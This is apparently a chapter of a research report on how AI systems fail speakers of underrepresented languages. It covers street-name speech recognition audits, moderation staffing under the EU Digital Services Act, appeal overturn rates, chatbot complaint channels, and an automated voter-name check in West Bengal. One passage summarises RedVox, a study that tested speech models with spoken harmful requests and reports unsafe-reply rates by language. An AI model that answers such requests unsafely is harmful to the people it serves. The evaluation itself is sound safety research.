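Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, ran the audit that comes closest to testing a complaint line. They asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names, and played the recordings to 15 models. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. (A summary by the company Together AI, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives the figure as 39% without explaining the difference.) The models got 64% of names right for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for those with another primary language. Only 19 people named English alone as a primary language and only 10 didn't name it at all, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

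One of the models, OpenAI's Whisper-Large, had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong. The word error rate is lower because it also counts easily recognised words such as "I'm on". Giving the models that accept instructions a list of all 29 names raised their accuracy to only 76%, so unfamiliarity with the names does not fully explain the errors.

Even in English, the words that identify a case are often the hardest to transcribe. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) found that speech-to-text models recovered 98% to 99% of dates and plain numbers in English workplace speech, but only 57% of postal addresses and 62% of email addresses. If a Hausa line fails to recover half of all addresses, a tester needs the English figure to know how much of that failure is due to the language.

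Results by language can also hide large regional differences. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested eight models on clinical speech in India. Almost all made the fewest errors in English and the most in Kannada, with Hindi in between. Yet the word error rate for English-speaking patients from western India reached 60.76%. The researchers attribute this partly to patients' use of abbreviations.

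People who run into these failures often give up without reporting them. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a voice system fails, 83% repeat themselves and 50% stop using it. In the three places where the survey asked about it, 71% speak more slowly. Some blame themselves, including one participant in Atlanta who said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

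Such a caller is unlikely to complain about the software. Once she stops calling, its records include no new calls from her, so its measured accuracy is higher than it would be across everyone the office is meant to serve. The participants were volunteers who regularly used voice technology, so the percentages may not hold for other speakers. But 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve the systems, which suggests recruiting speakers need not be the main obstacle.

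### Spoken instructions

Some newer models take in audio without first producing a transcript, so a caller or auditor has no written record of what the model heard and has only the reply to judge by. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models with harmful requests and stereotypes in real voices. The models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of those in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Commercial models did much better than most open ones. One open model, Voxtral, reached 28% in French and Spanish. Harmful or borderline replies were most common when the harmful part of the request was spoken.

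All five languages are well resourced, so the results can't show how large the gap would be in Hausa. Few developers seem to be checking for such gaps. Savoldi and colleagues looked at the documentation for 38 speech models and found non-English safety tests for only 8% of them.

A model can give a safe reply without understanding the request. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its replies were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request, and this happened more often with non-native speakers of English. Accent made little or no measurable difference to the replies of five of the eight models, a more encouraging result than that of the street-name audit. However, the test included only 18 English speakers, so it could easily have missed moderate effects.

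### Whether the gap is permanent

These results suggest that voice channels don't currently work for many African languages. Sahara averages a 24% word error rate on unscripted speech, and even at that rate, only about 4% of 12-word sentences would be transcribed correctly if errors were independent.

But speech recognition already works far better in some languages. On unscripted speech, Sahara's word error rate was 7.1% in Swahili and 6.6% in Kinyarwanda, while the largest Meta model tested had rates of 7.8% and 10.4%. Diallo and colleagues give 5% to 15% as the usual range for commercial-grade systems in well-resourced languages. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on similar recordings, so error rates may be higher for new callers. Even so, the results show that enough suitable data can bring error rates down to these levels.

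A small model from a regional developer can outperform a much larger one. In the Bambara test, a RobotsMali model with 114 million parameters got 48.3% of words wrong, while a Meta model with seven billion got 62.6% wrong. Models can also improve quickly. For example, Sahara's error rate fell from 59.9% to 35.9% between two versions. To improve recognition of accented speech, Zhou and colleagues used a text-to-speech program to copy voices speaking other languages and insert American street names. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these artificial clips raised accuracy on street names by nearly 60%, relative to the starting level, for speakers whose primary language was not only English.

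Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had supported before. Keren and colleagues report a character error rate of 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages they grouped and tested. Among languages with under ten hours of training recordings, only 36% reached that level.

The threshold is also more lenient than it sounds, because a language can pass with a third of its words wrong. In PazaBench, the same model had median error rates of 9% for characters and 34% for words. The type of recording also matters. One version of the model got 2.9% of characters wrong on a large collection of mostly religious recordings and 20.3% wrong on recordings that Meta commissioned from local speakers, though the two sets also cover different languages.

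The model's most useful feature for a neglected language may be that speakers can add the language themselves, by supplying a few transcribed recordings when they use the model, without retraining it. In a trial on 32 languages that Meta had left out of training, ten examples brought the character error rate to 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the better of two ordinary models given none. Because the examples need transcripts, speakers without a standard spelling must first agree on one.

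### A test with real callers

None of these benchmarks can tell an office whether its own line works for its own callers. The street-name audit is a good model for a test that can, because it uses ordinary speakers and scores the words that matter. A complaint line needs a few more steps:

1. Recruit people who resemble the office's callers, including some who have given up on voice systems. Record their first language, region and accent.
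2. Describe a situation aloud or show it in pictures, then have each person phone in a complaint in their own words, on their own phone. Don't give them a text to read or ask them to avoid English.
3. Have two native speakers transcribe every call and agree on which spellings to accept. Before they see the software's output, they should mark the words that carry the complaint: negations, amounts, dates, names, places and what the caller wants done.
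4. Run the calls through the line exactly as the public would use it. If it refuses a call, treats it as the wrong language or loses the caller, count a failure.
5. Give the transcripts to a clerk who hasn't heard the calls, and ask what each caller wants. A native speaker then compares the answers with the recordings.
6. Report the word error rate, the share of marked words that came out wrong, the share of complaints with every marked word right, and the share that the clerk understood. Give each figure separately by language and accent, and repeat the test in English.

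The share of complaints with every marked word right will often be low. If a complaint has five marked words and the software gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all five right in 59% of complaints, assuming errors are independent. At 73%, Whisper-Large's accuracy on street names, that share falls to 21%. The clerk's answers are a useful check on this figure because a person can often correct a misspelt name but can't restore a missing "not".

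With about 120 callers in each group and one complaint from each, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 64% and 46%. As with the reading test, repeated tries by one person provide less information than the same number of tries by different people.

Recordings of complaints need careful protection, because a voice can identify the caller. Only half of the participants in the RedVox project, who were researchers themselves, agreed to have their recordings published. People complaining about a tax officer have more to fear from being identified. An office can avoid the problem by running the software on its own computers and publishing only the scores.

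If a group's results are poor, the office can have the line read the complaint back and let the caller reject it. The office should also keep the recording with the transcript, so that a reviewer who speaks Hausa can listen to what the tailor said.

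## Checking whether reports and appeals get a competent answer

Even if the tailor's complaint reaches the tax office in full, someone still has to decide whether she is right, explain the decision to her, and cancel the levy if she doesn't owe it. Organisations that use AI rarely publish how well they do this in each language. Social media companies have the longest record, because their users have contested automated decisions about posts and accounts for years. Most of the evidence in this section therefore comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts may stay on a platform.

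### Six stages from form to remedy

Language can defeat a complaint at any stage:

| Stage | How it fails | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The form or the rules are not in the person's language | Whether she can complete it without help |
| Language detection | Software mistakes the language or can't place a mixture | Share of real complaints that reach the right queue |
| Automated triage | Software closes a valid complaint or ranks it last | Share of valid complaints that reach a person |
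| Human review | The reviewer reads a poor translation or an unfamiliar dialect | Agreement with speakers who judge the same case independently |
| Explanation | The reply is in English or gives no real reason | Whether she can say why she lost and what she can do next |
| Remedy | Nobody carries out the decision | What has changed a month later |

The form is the easiest stage to check, but a translated form is weak evidence about the later stages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues) found that Twitter, now X, had an interface in Greek, Czech and Romanian but no moderators for those languages. It had moderators for Tagalog but no Tagalog interface.

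Language detection has to work on the way people write. Many North Africans type Arabic in Latin letters, young Kenyans use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili, and Tamil speakers often mix English into Tamil written in Roman script. If a complaint arrives by phone, transcription errors make its language even harder to identify.

There are far more posts than reviewers can read, so triage software largely determines which cases they see. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% in Spanish.

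Reviewers who don't know the language have to rely on translation, which can change their judgement. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people who read objectionable posts in English translation judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the Mandarin originals. Translation can distort a complaint in the same way, and the reviewer can't detect this from the translation alone.

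### What users and moderators reported in four languages

The most detailed study of moderation in underrepresented languages is *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington. It compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the spoken Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators. They also held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts and focus groups with 25 users and creators in the Maghreb.

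| Language | Respondents who had content removed or restricted | Who reviews | How users get round moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | Moderators who also handle other Arabic dialects | Altered spellings, emojis, mass reporting, help from civil society groups |
| Swahili | 22% | Mostly Kenyans, even for Tanzanian posts | Mass reporting, personal contacts, civil society groups |
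| Tamil | 58% | Often people hired for their English, who read machine translations | Asterisks, extra spaces, Latin letters, cropped images |
| Quechua | 42% | A few speakers for many varieties, sometimes with machine translation into Spanish | Posting in Quechua instead of Spanish |

The survey can't show how much worse these users fare than English speakers, because it had no English-speaking comparison group. Digital rights organisations distributed it, so it may have attracted people with grievances. Swahili speakers had the fewest removals, but this could mean either that moderators judged their posts well or that nobody checked many of them.

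About two-thirds of respondents had reported somebody else's post. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, and Swahili speakers described better results. But in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), 46% of the 107 Swahili speakers who had reported something said the platform acted on it. Nearly all the others said it did nothing or that they didn't know what it did.

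A Tanzanian content creator told Elswah that she had repeatedly reported a Facebook account impersonating a relative. After a month without a result, she contacted someone she knew at Meta, who asked her to email him. The account was gone in less than two hours. Meta could evidently solve the problem quickly, so the delay must have come from the ordinary reporting route, which users without a contact at Meta have to rely on.

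The moderators' accounts help explain such failures. Most of them work for outsourcing firms, and those Elswah and colleagues interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each over seven working hours. Training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, and moderators described the dialect test at the end as easy.

Even a native speaker may be the wrong reviewer. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, and the firms in Nairobi hired only Kenyans. A Kenyan moderator could therefore mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for abuse. Former Quechua moderators said they worked from rules written in Spanish and left some harmful Quechua posts up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the posts broke no written rule.

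JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators review posts from their own country, and its users seem happier with the results. It has only three million users and relies mainly on human moderators, so a global company would struggle to do the same in every language. But the company could assign just appeals this way, since there are far fewer appeals than posts.

The workarounds also affect oversight, because someone who disguises a word to get past a filter has no removal to appeal, and the filter's mistake never appears in the company's figures. Weak moderation in Quechua gives people some freedom in what they post, but it also leaves them less protected from abuse, and Quechua speakers reported more harassment when they used the language.

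### How many reviewers each language has

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) made it possible to compare moderation staffing across languages. Article 42 requires very large online platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to report their moderation staffing for each official language of the member states. They must also report their moderators' qualifications and language expertise, and the accuracy of automated moderation in each language.

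Tonneau and colleagues collected the moderator counts that six companies published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They estimated each language's share of 375 million tweets and about 26,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos to work out how much content its moderators had to cover. They then divided each language's moderator count by its amount of content and compared the result with that for English.

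Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators per unit of content as English on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. YouTube gave most other EU languages proportionally more moderators than English, so a large company can evidently staff smaller languages when it chooses to. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, though Italian posts were 78 times as common. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language. The same was true of about 8 million people on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat.

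These ratios probably overstate the gap for Spanish and Portuguese. The tweets came from around the world, but the moderator counts cover the service offered in the EU, so they would leave out any separate team for Latin America. Even equal ratios wouldn't guarantee equal service, because a language with poor automated moderation needs more people per post to correct the software's mistakes. Tech Policy Press's *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* argues for judging companies by what users can do in their language instead of by what the companies spend on it.

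Adding volunteers may not fill the gap. X's Community Notes lets users attach corrections to posts, but a note needs ratings from people with differing political views. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a small language may have too few raters even if they represent the range of its speakers' political views.

Companies now publish these figures in a machine-readable template with standard categories. The first round was due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The template should make it much easier to repeat the comparison by Tonneau and colleagues and track the results over time.

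The new reports have two gaps in what they show about underrepresented languages. They need only cover the official languages of EU countries, which excludes Hausa, Tamil and Quechua. A company may also measure its software's accuracy in ways that overstate it. If it counts a decision as wrong only when a user appeals and wins, the software will look most accurate in the languages whose speakers rarely appeal.

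### Why overturn rates are hard to interpret

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision. The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. These reversals are a success for users, as the Commission says, but they also mean that platforms made almost 50 million decisions that they later withdrew.

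A high overturn rate can result from bad first decisions, careful review, or both. It also depends on who appeals:

overturn rate = (share of appeals that are valid × share of valid appeals granted) + (share that are invalid × share of invalid appeals granted)

The following invented figures give two languages the same overturn rate. For simplicity, reviewers never grant an invalid appeal.

| | English | Hausa |
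|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 600 | 200 |
| Appeals granted | 270 | 150 |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of all wrong decisions corrected | 54% | 7.5% |

The overturn rate doesn't show that the Hausa system makes four times as many mistakes as the English one. It also doesn't show that Hausa users contest only 15% of those mistakes, compared with 60% in English, or that the Hausa reviewers miss half of the valid appeals they receive.

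Real figures are even harder to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes and issued about 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could examine the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

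In the other 72% of decisions, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. But a default decision doesn't show whether the platform was right, and many users who received one complained that the process had failed them.

The overturn rate also depends on the type of case. When users complained that a platform had left harmful content up, the centre overturned 70% of decisions about hate speech but 31% of those about misinformation. A language community that mostly reports hate speech would therefore have a higher overturn rate than one that mostly reports misinformation, even with the same reviewers.

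The centre's results for two campaign groups are the closest its report comes to comparing languages. It overturned 84% of the decisions disputed by digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% of those disputed by "NEVER AGAIN", a Polish one. Nearly all the Slovak cases involved hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. The gap could mean that moderation is worse in Slovak or equally that digiQ picked clearer cases, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

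People can dispute content in most EU languages, but they must fill in the centre's form in one of seven of the EU's 24 official languages: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. Even so, Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Organisations with multilingual staff may have filed many of those disputes, and someone who reads only Lithuanian would still need help with the form.

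Winning a dispute often changes nothing, because Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are not binding. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ, "NEVER AGAIN" and a third group, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Its overturn rate for these groups was 68%, but the decisions had almost no effect on what people saw.

### The figures to collect for each language

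A regulator or company comparing languages needs the following figures for each one. The same figures apply to government decisions, including those of the automated name check in West Bengal.

1. The number of decisions, and how many of them software made alone.
2. Appeals per 100 decisions. In the example, this is 9 in English and 5 in Hausa.
3. The time from complaint to final answer, both for the typical case and for the slowest tenth.
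4. The overturn rate for each type of case, without default decisions.
5. The share of rejected appeals that were in fact valid.
6. The share of decisions that were wrong but that nobody appealed.
7. The share of successful appeals after which someone actually carried out the remedy.

A company can't get the fifth and sixth figures from its existing records. It has to draw a random sample of cases and ask two native speakers who know the rules to judge each one without seeing the original decision. If they disagree, a third speaker decides.

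In the example, 150 of the 350 rejected Hausa appeals (43%) were valid, compared with 30 of 630 (5%) in English. This difference shows that the Hausa review is weak. Of the 9,500 Hausa decisions that nobody appealed, 1,700 (18%) were wrong. A random sample of 400 of these decisions would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points.

If a company can run only one of these checks, it should sample the decisions that nobody appealed. These include cases where people didn't understand the decision, couldn't use the appeal form or expected nobody to answer. The Digital Services Act doesn't require companies to publish such a sample, or to break down appeals, reversals and response times by language.

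### Reporting a fault to an AI assistant

Some of this evidence applies fairly directly to chatbots. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude also use software to detect violations, ban accounts and handle appeals from users in many countries, so the same gaps in language detection, staffing and explanation could easily arise.

Getting a chatbot's wrong answer corrected is likely to be harder than getting a post restored. The company has made no decision that the user can appeal. The conversation is also private, so other users can't join in reporting the fault. And the remedy may be a change to the model months later, which the person who complained will probably never hear about.

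Chatbot companies may overcome language barriers better than the platforms CDT studied, because the best current models handle several African languages far better than those of 2024, when CDT did much of its research. A company could use such a model to translate complaints for reviewers and write replies in the user's language. It is easy to test whether the translations are good enough, but companies have to offer the service first.

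OpenAI doesn't seem to offer replies in the user's own language. On its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, it asks people to write in English and says that it will otherwise use internal translation tools and reply in English. This request appears between the contact details for authorities and those for users, so it isn't clear whether it applies to both. If it does, someone who can complain only in Greek will get a reply in English, which she may not be able to read.

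On the same page, OpenAI tells EU users to contact it through an AI chat window and gives a phone number. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says people can appeal an enforcement action by emailing the company or contacting its support service, but doesn't mention languages. OpenAI's figures for 2025 follow the EU template. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes breaking them down by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction, but not by language.

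A small test suggests that the reporting form worked badly even in English. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered one report within two weeks, without saying which. It may have acted on others without replying. All the reports came from one account in one day, so software may have treated them as duplicates. The test is too narrow to generalise from, but it shows why a test in Hausa needs an English baseline.

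Anthropic publishes more about appeals. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 3.5 appeals per 100 bans and an overturn rate of about 11%. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, or about 5 per 100 bans.

The overturn rate is well below the 30% for EU platforms, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate, because many of the accounts may belong to spammers who never appeal or who appeal without cause. Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by language, so readers can't tell whether a Hausa speaker is more likely to lose an account by mistake or less likely to get it back. The figures also cover only bans, not what happens when someone reports a bad answer.

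Outsiders can test a reporting channel without the company's data by sending matched complaints:

1. Collect genuine faults in the assistant's answers, and have a subject expert confirm each one.
2. Have a native speaker report each fault in Hausa and another report the same fault in English, both in their own words and with the same amount of evidence.
3. Send the reports from ordinary accounts over several weeks, in random order.
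4. Record whether a reply came, how long it took, what language it was in and whether it dealt with the actual complaint.
5. Give the replies to Hausa speakers who resemble the service's users, and ask them what the company decided and why.
6. After a month, and again after the next model release, check whether the fault is still there.

As in the reading test, about 95 cases in each group are enough to detect a 20-point gap, such as 50% success in English and 30% in Hausa. The test should also include some unfounded complaints, to check whether complaints are being granted without review. Testers should arrange the unfounded complaints with the company in advance, since OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse the process.

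### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU the right to report illegal content to online platforms. If a platform removes their post or suspends their account, it must give them clear reasons. They then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must not decide the complaint using automation alone. If they are still dissatisfied, they can take the dispute to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

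The Act mentions language in several places, but it doesn't give users a right to complain in their own:

- Very large platforms and search engines must publish their terms in the official languages of every EU country where they operate.
- A dispute body must be able to settle disputes in at least one official EU language. One is enough.
- The Act's recitals encourage companies to choose contact languages that are not themselves an obstacle. This passage concerns communication with authorities.

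The Act also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and without discrimination. A user could argue that a platform breaks this rule if its reviewers can't read her complaint. This argument seems reasonable, but it would be much stronger if the Act mentioned the reviewer's language.

Some of these rules will soon matter more for chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

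Even with the designation, OpenAI won't have to say whether anyone on its staff reads Greek or Estonian, although it counts about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The duty to report moderators and accuracy by language applies to very large platforms, and Article 42 doesn't extend it to search engines. Researchers may be able to get those figures through the Act's data-access rules if they can show that poor handling of complaints in some languages contributes to a systemic risk.

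The EU's AI Act adds a right to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of it. For certain high-risk uses, such as decisions about public benefits, it also gives people a right to an explanation and requires developers to report serious incidents. These provisions don't specify the language in which a person may complain or receive the explanation. Lawmakers have been revising the timetable for high-risk systems, so a tester should check which duties already apply. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* describes the company's contact form for the Act, which is for documentation requests and copyright complaints, so a user who wants to report a wrong answer needs another route.

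The United States has no general federal right to appeal an AI system's decision or to get a chatbot's answer corrected. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and also lets the public report them. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law sets language requirements for these reports. Both concern potential catastrophes, so a wrong answer about a shop levy would fall far below their thresholds in any language.

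## A worked case: appeals against an automated name check in West Bengal

In late 2025, the Election Commission of India used software to compare the voters of West Bengal, a state where most people speak Bengali, with the state's 2002 electoral rolls. The software flagged about 13.1 million people as suspicious. Judicial officers later removed 2.7 million people from the roll, and most of their appeals were still undecided in November 2026. Unlike the tailor in Kano, these voters had many officials who spoke their language. Local staff could often see at a glance that a flag was wrong, but they had little time or freedom to act on it.

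### How the check worked

The Commission called the exercise a Special Intensive Revision, or SIR. Every voter had to return a form. Scroll's *West Bengal SIR* reports that about 5.8 million forms never came back, in many cases because the voter had died, moved away or already enrolled elsewhere. Voters who returned the form had to show that they or an older relative appeared on the 2002 roll or, if they couldn't, prove their eligibility with documents.

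The Reporters’ Collective, a group of investigative journalists, pieced together the process from internal records and interviews with officials:

1. Computers turned the paper rolls of 2002, most of them in Bengali, into digital text.
2. A program rewrote the Bengali names in Roman letters, which is called transliteration.
3. Booth-level officers, the officials responsible for each polling area, typed in the details from voters' new forms.
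4. Software compared the two sets of records and flagged "logical discrepancies".

The software flagged a voter in any of these cases, as The Reporters’ Collective lists them:

- More than six voters claimed the same ancestor.
- A parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter.
- A grandparent was less than 40 years older.
- The relative's name did not match the 2002 entry.
- The voter's gender did not fit the name.

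*Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), an interim order issued by the Supreme Court of India on 19 January, gives the upper limit for parents as 50 years. The Commission hasn't published its rules, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the limit or one of the lists is wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested the first step properly. A senior election official told the journalists that he didn't know whether the digitised rolls were 95% or 60% accurate. With roughly 70 million voters to match, even a 5% error rate could produce 3.5 million false flags.

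### Why one name has several spellings

Bengali has its own script, and there is no single agreed way to write it in Roman letters. A program typically converts a name letter by letter, whereas a family uses whichever spelling ended up on its school certificates and identity cards. Names from Arabic and Persian change script twice, first into Bengali and then into Roman letters. Bengali has no separate letter for the sound "z", for example, so the program may turn the name Reza into "Reja".

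Bhaumik, in *Logical discrepancy*, and The Reporters' Collective describe several kinds of mismatch:

| Records | Why they conflict | What could prevent the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nitai and Netai | One vowel differs | Ignoring very small differences |
| Mukhopadhyay and Mukherjee | Long and short forms of one surname | A list of equivalent surnames |
| Mohammed and Md | A customary abbreviation | A list of abbreviations |
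| Xalxo and Khalkho | The Oraon community's usual English spelling doesn't follow the Bengali letters | A list of community spellings |
| Six men called Babar Ali Biswas | Different people share a name | Comparing addresses or ages too |

British administrators simplified the surname Mukhopadhyay to Mukherjee and Bandyopadhyay to Banerjee, and both forms remain in use, sometimes within one family. Bidit Mukherjee, a college professor, received a notice because the 2002 roll listed his father as Mukhopadhyay. The check would have flagged him even with perfect transliteration, because the two forms also differ in Bengali.

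In the Biswas case, the software made the opposite error. It treated six men as one, added up their children and flagged the total as too high. As a result, a state legislator and his two brothers received notices. Software that tolerates more variation in spelling will merge more people who merely have similar names, so a developer has to measure both kinds of error.

### From flags to tribunals

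The 13.1 million people flagged in mid-December 2025 were about 17% of the electorate. By 2 January, the number had fallen to 9.5 million. The Commission did not explain how it had resolved the other cases, and it kept adding criteria. On 19 January, the Supreme Court recorded that about 14 million people had received notices to verify their documents, 13.6 million of them for logical discrepancies. The Court ordered officials to display the names in public places and to let voters send representatives to hearings.

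On 20 February, the Supreme Court of India cited a "trust deficit" between the state government and the Commission and handed the unresolved cases to judicial officers. About 700 officers from West Bengal, Odisha and Jharkhand dealt with roughly 6 million cases, according to The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals*. At one point they cleared nearly 200,000 a day (Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals*). At that rate, each officer averaged about 285 cases a day, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

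The judicial officers kept 3.27 million people on the voter roll and removed 2.72 million. The Week's *Voters in the dark as 90.82 lakh names deleted from West Bengal* (2026) puts total deletions at 9.08 million (a lakh is 100,000), including 6.37 million made before the officers' decisions.

The Commission set up 19 appellate tribunals in March, on the Supreme Court's orders. In April, the court refused to let people with pending appeals vote in that spring's state election. Chief Justice Surya Kant argued that letting them vote would also mean suspending the votes of people whose inclusion someone else had challenged, as Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* reports.

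By 7 August, the tribunals had received 3,810,620 appeals and decided 82,782 of them, or 2.2%, according to an official reply obtained by The Wire, an Indian news site. The voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 of the decided cases and off it in the other 7,339.

On 23 November, the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters' appeals first and ordered the Commission to increase the number of tribunals. Appeals against other people's inclusion could wait because they did "not involve any urgency" (order quoted in Roy, *West Bengal SIR*). The court also gave priority to appeals from the area covered by Kolkata's upcoming municipal election.

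### How many deleted voters are waiting

The 3.8 million appeals include challenges to other people's inclusion on the roll, so the total doesn't show how many voters were deleted. Jain (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, reported that lawyers told the Supreme Court on 25 August that about 80% of the appeals were such challenges, leaving about 700,000 from people seeking to return to the roll. A month later, Jain reported that the Commission's own affidavit gave a very different split, with 2.2 million appeals by excluded voters and 1.6 million (42%) against inclusions.

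The Commission's figures are probably better, because it had access to the records and the court had ordered it to produce a breakdown. The lawyers' number may also have been out of date. Millennium Post's *Bengal SIR* shows that counsel had already mentioned about 700,000 appeals in early April, when they expected several hundred thousand more.

State election officers filed the appeals against inclusions. According to Roy, in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office*, the Commission says these officers acted under Supreme Court orders and never brought the matter to the Commission. Judicial officers had already ruled in favour of the voters being challenged. If each appeal concerns a different person, about half of the people the judicial officers cleared now face a second challenge.

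The published counts of appeals look inconsistent partly because they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 3.81 million | All appeals received |
| 7 August | 3.73 million | All appeals not yet decided |
| 23 November | 3.83 million | All appeals received |
| 23 November | 2.22 million | Appeals seeking restoration |
| 23 November | 1.61 million | Appeals against inclusion |

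The November figures come from Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026). At that month's hearing, the lawyer Prashant Bhushan said the tribunals had received about 3.8 million appeals and decided about 100,000 of them, and that 2.2 million were pending. The first two figures imply that about 3.7 million were pending, but 2.2 million makes sense if he meant only the appeals by deleted voters.

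The Wire had used the lawyers' figure to calculate that 2 million of the 2.72 million people removed by judicial officers did not appeal. The Commission's breakdown lists 2.22 million restoration appeals, so the number who did not appeal could be as low as 500,000. It would be higher if some people appealed twice or if some appeals came from people removed earlier.

### Which steps used AI, and who made the decisions

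No published source establishes that the Commission used machine learning. Engineers commonly use it to read scanned text and transliterate names, but the Commission hasn't disclosed its methods, and The Reporters' Collective mentions only "algorithms". The age and family rules need only arithmetic. The case is still useful evidence about oversight of AI, because people face the same difficulties contesting a false match whether or not the software learned its rules from data.

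The software also didn't remove anyone by itself. The Commission told the Supreme Court that notices were not generated automatically and that registration officers, who are in charge of each constituency's roll, signed them after "application of mind". The journalists found officers printing notices in bulk and signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day with help from a few deputies. Even if four people shared 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they would have less than half a minute for each.

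Most of the officials spoke anonymously, but the court's figure of 14 million notices supports their account. That is nearly 48,000 for each of West Bengal's 294 constituencies. The first notices went out on 27 December, so officers had to issue an average of about 2,000 a day in each constituency to reach that total by 19 January. They can't have considered many of those cases individually.

The Commission has defended the revision as essential to an accurate roll, and early on it called claims of mass disenfranchisement "highly exaggerated" (The Tribune's *Allegations of mass voter deletion in West Bengal highly exaggerated*). The roll did need work, since nobody had revised it in depth for over 20 years. But during the earlier revision in Bihar, the Commission had told the Supreme Court that software for finding duplicate voters gave variable results and flagged many people who weren't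 duplicates. It therefore had good reason to test the West Bengal software before summoning millions of people.

### How much transliteration explains

Missing forms led to 5.8 million of the 9.08 million deletions, so transliteration can't explain most of the total. It may have contributed to many of the 2.72 million removals by judicial officers, but the Commission hasn't published how many flags each rule produced. Booth-level officers told The Reporters' Collective that minor inconsistencies far outnumbered serious mismatches. This suggests spelling caused a large share of the flags, though not necessarily of the removals.

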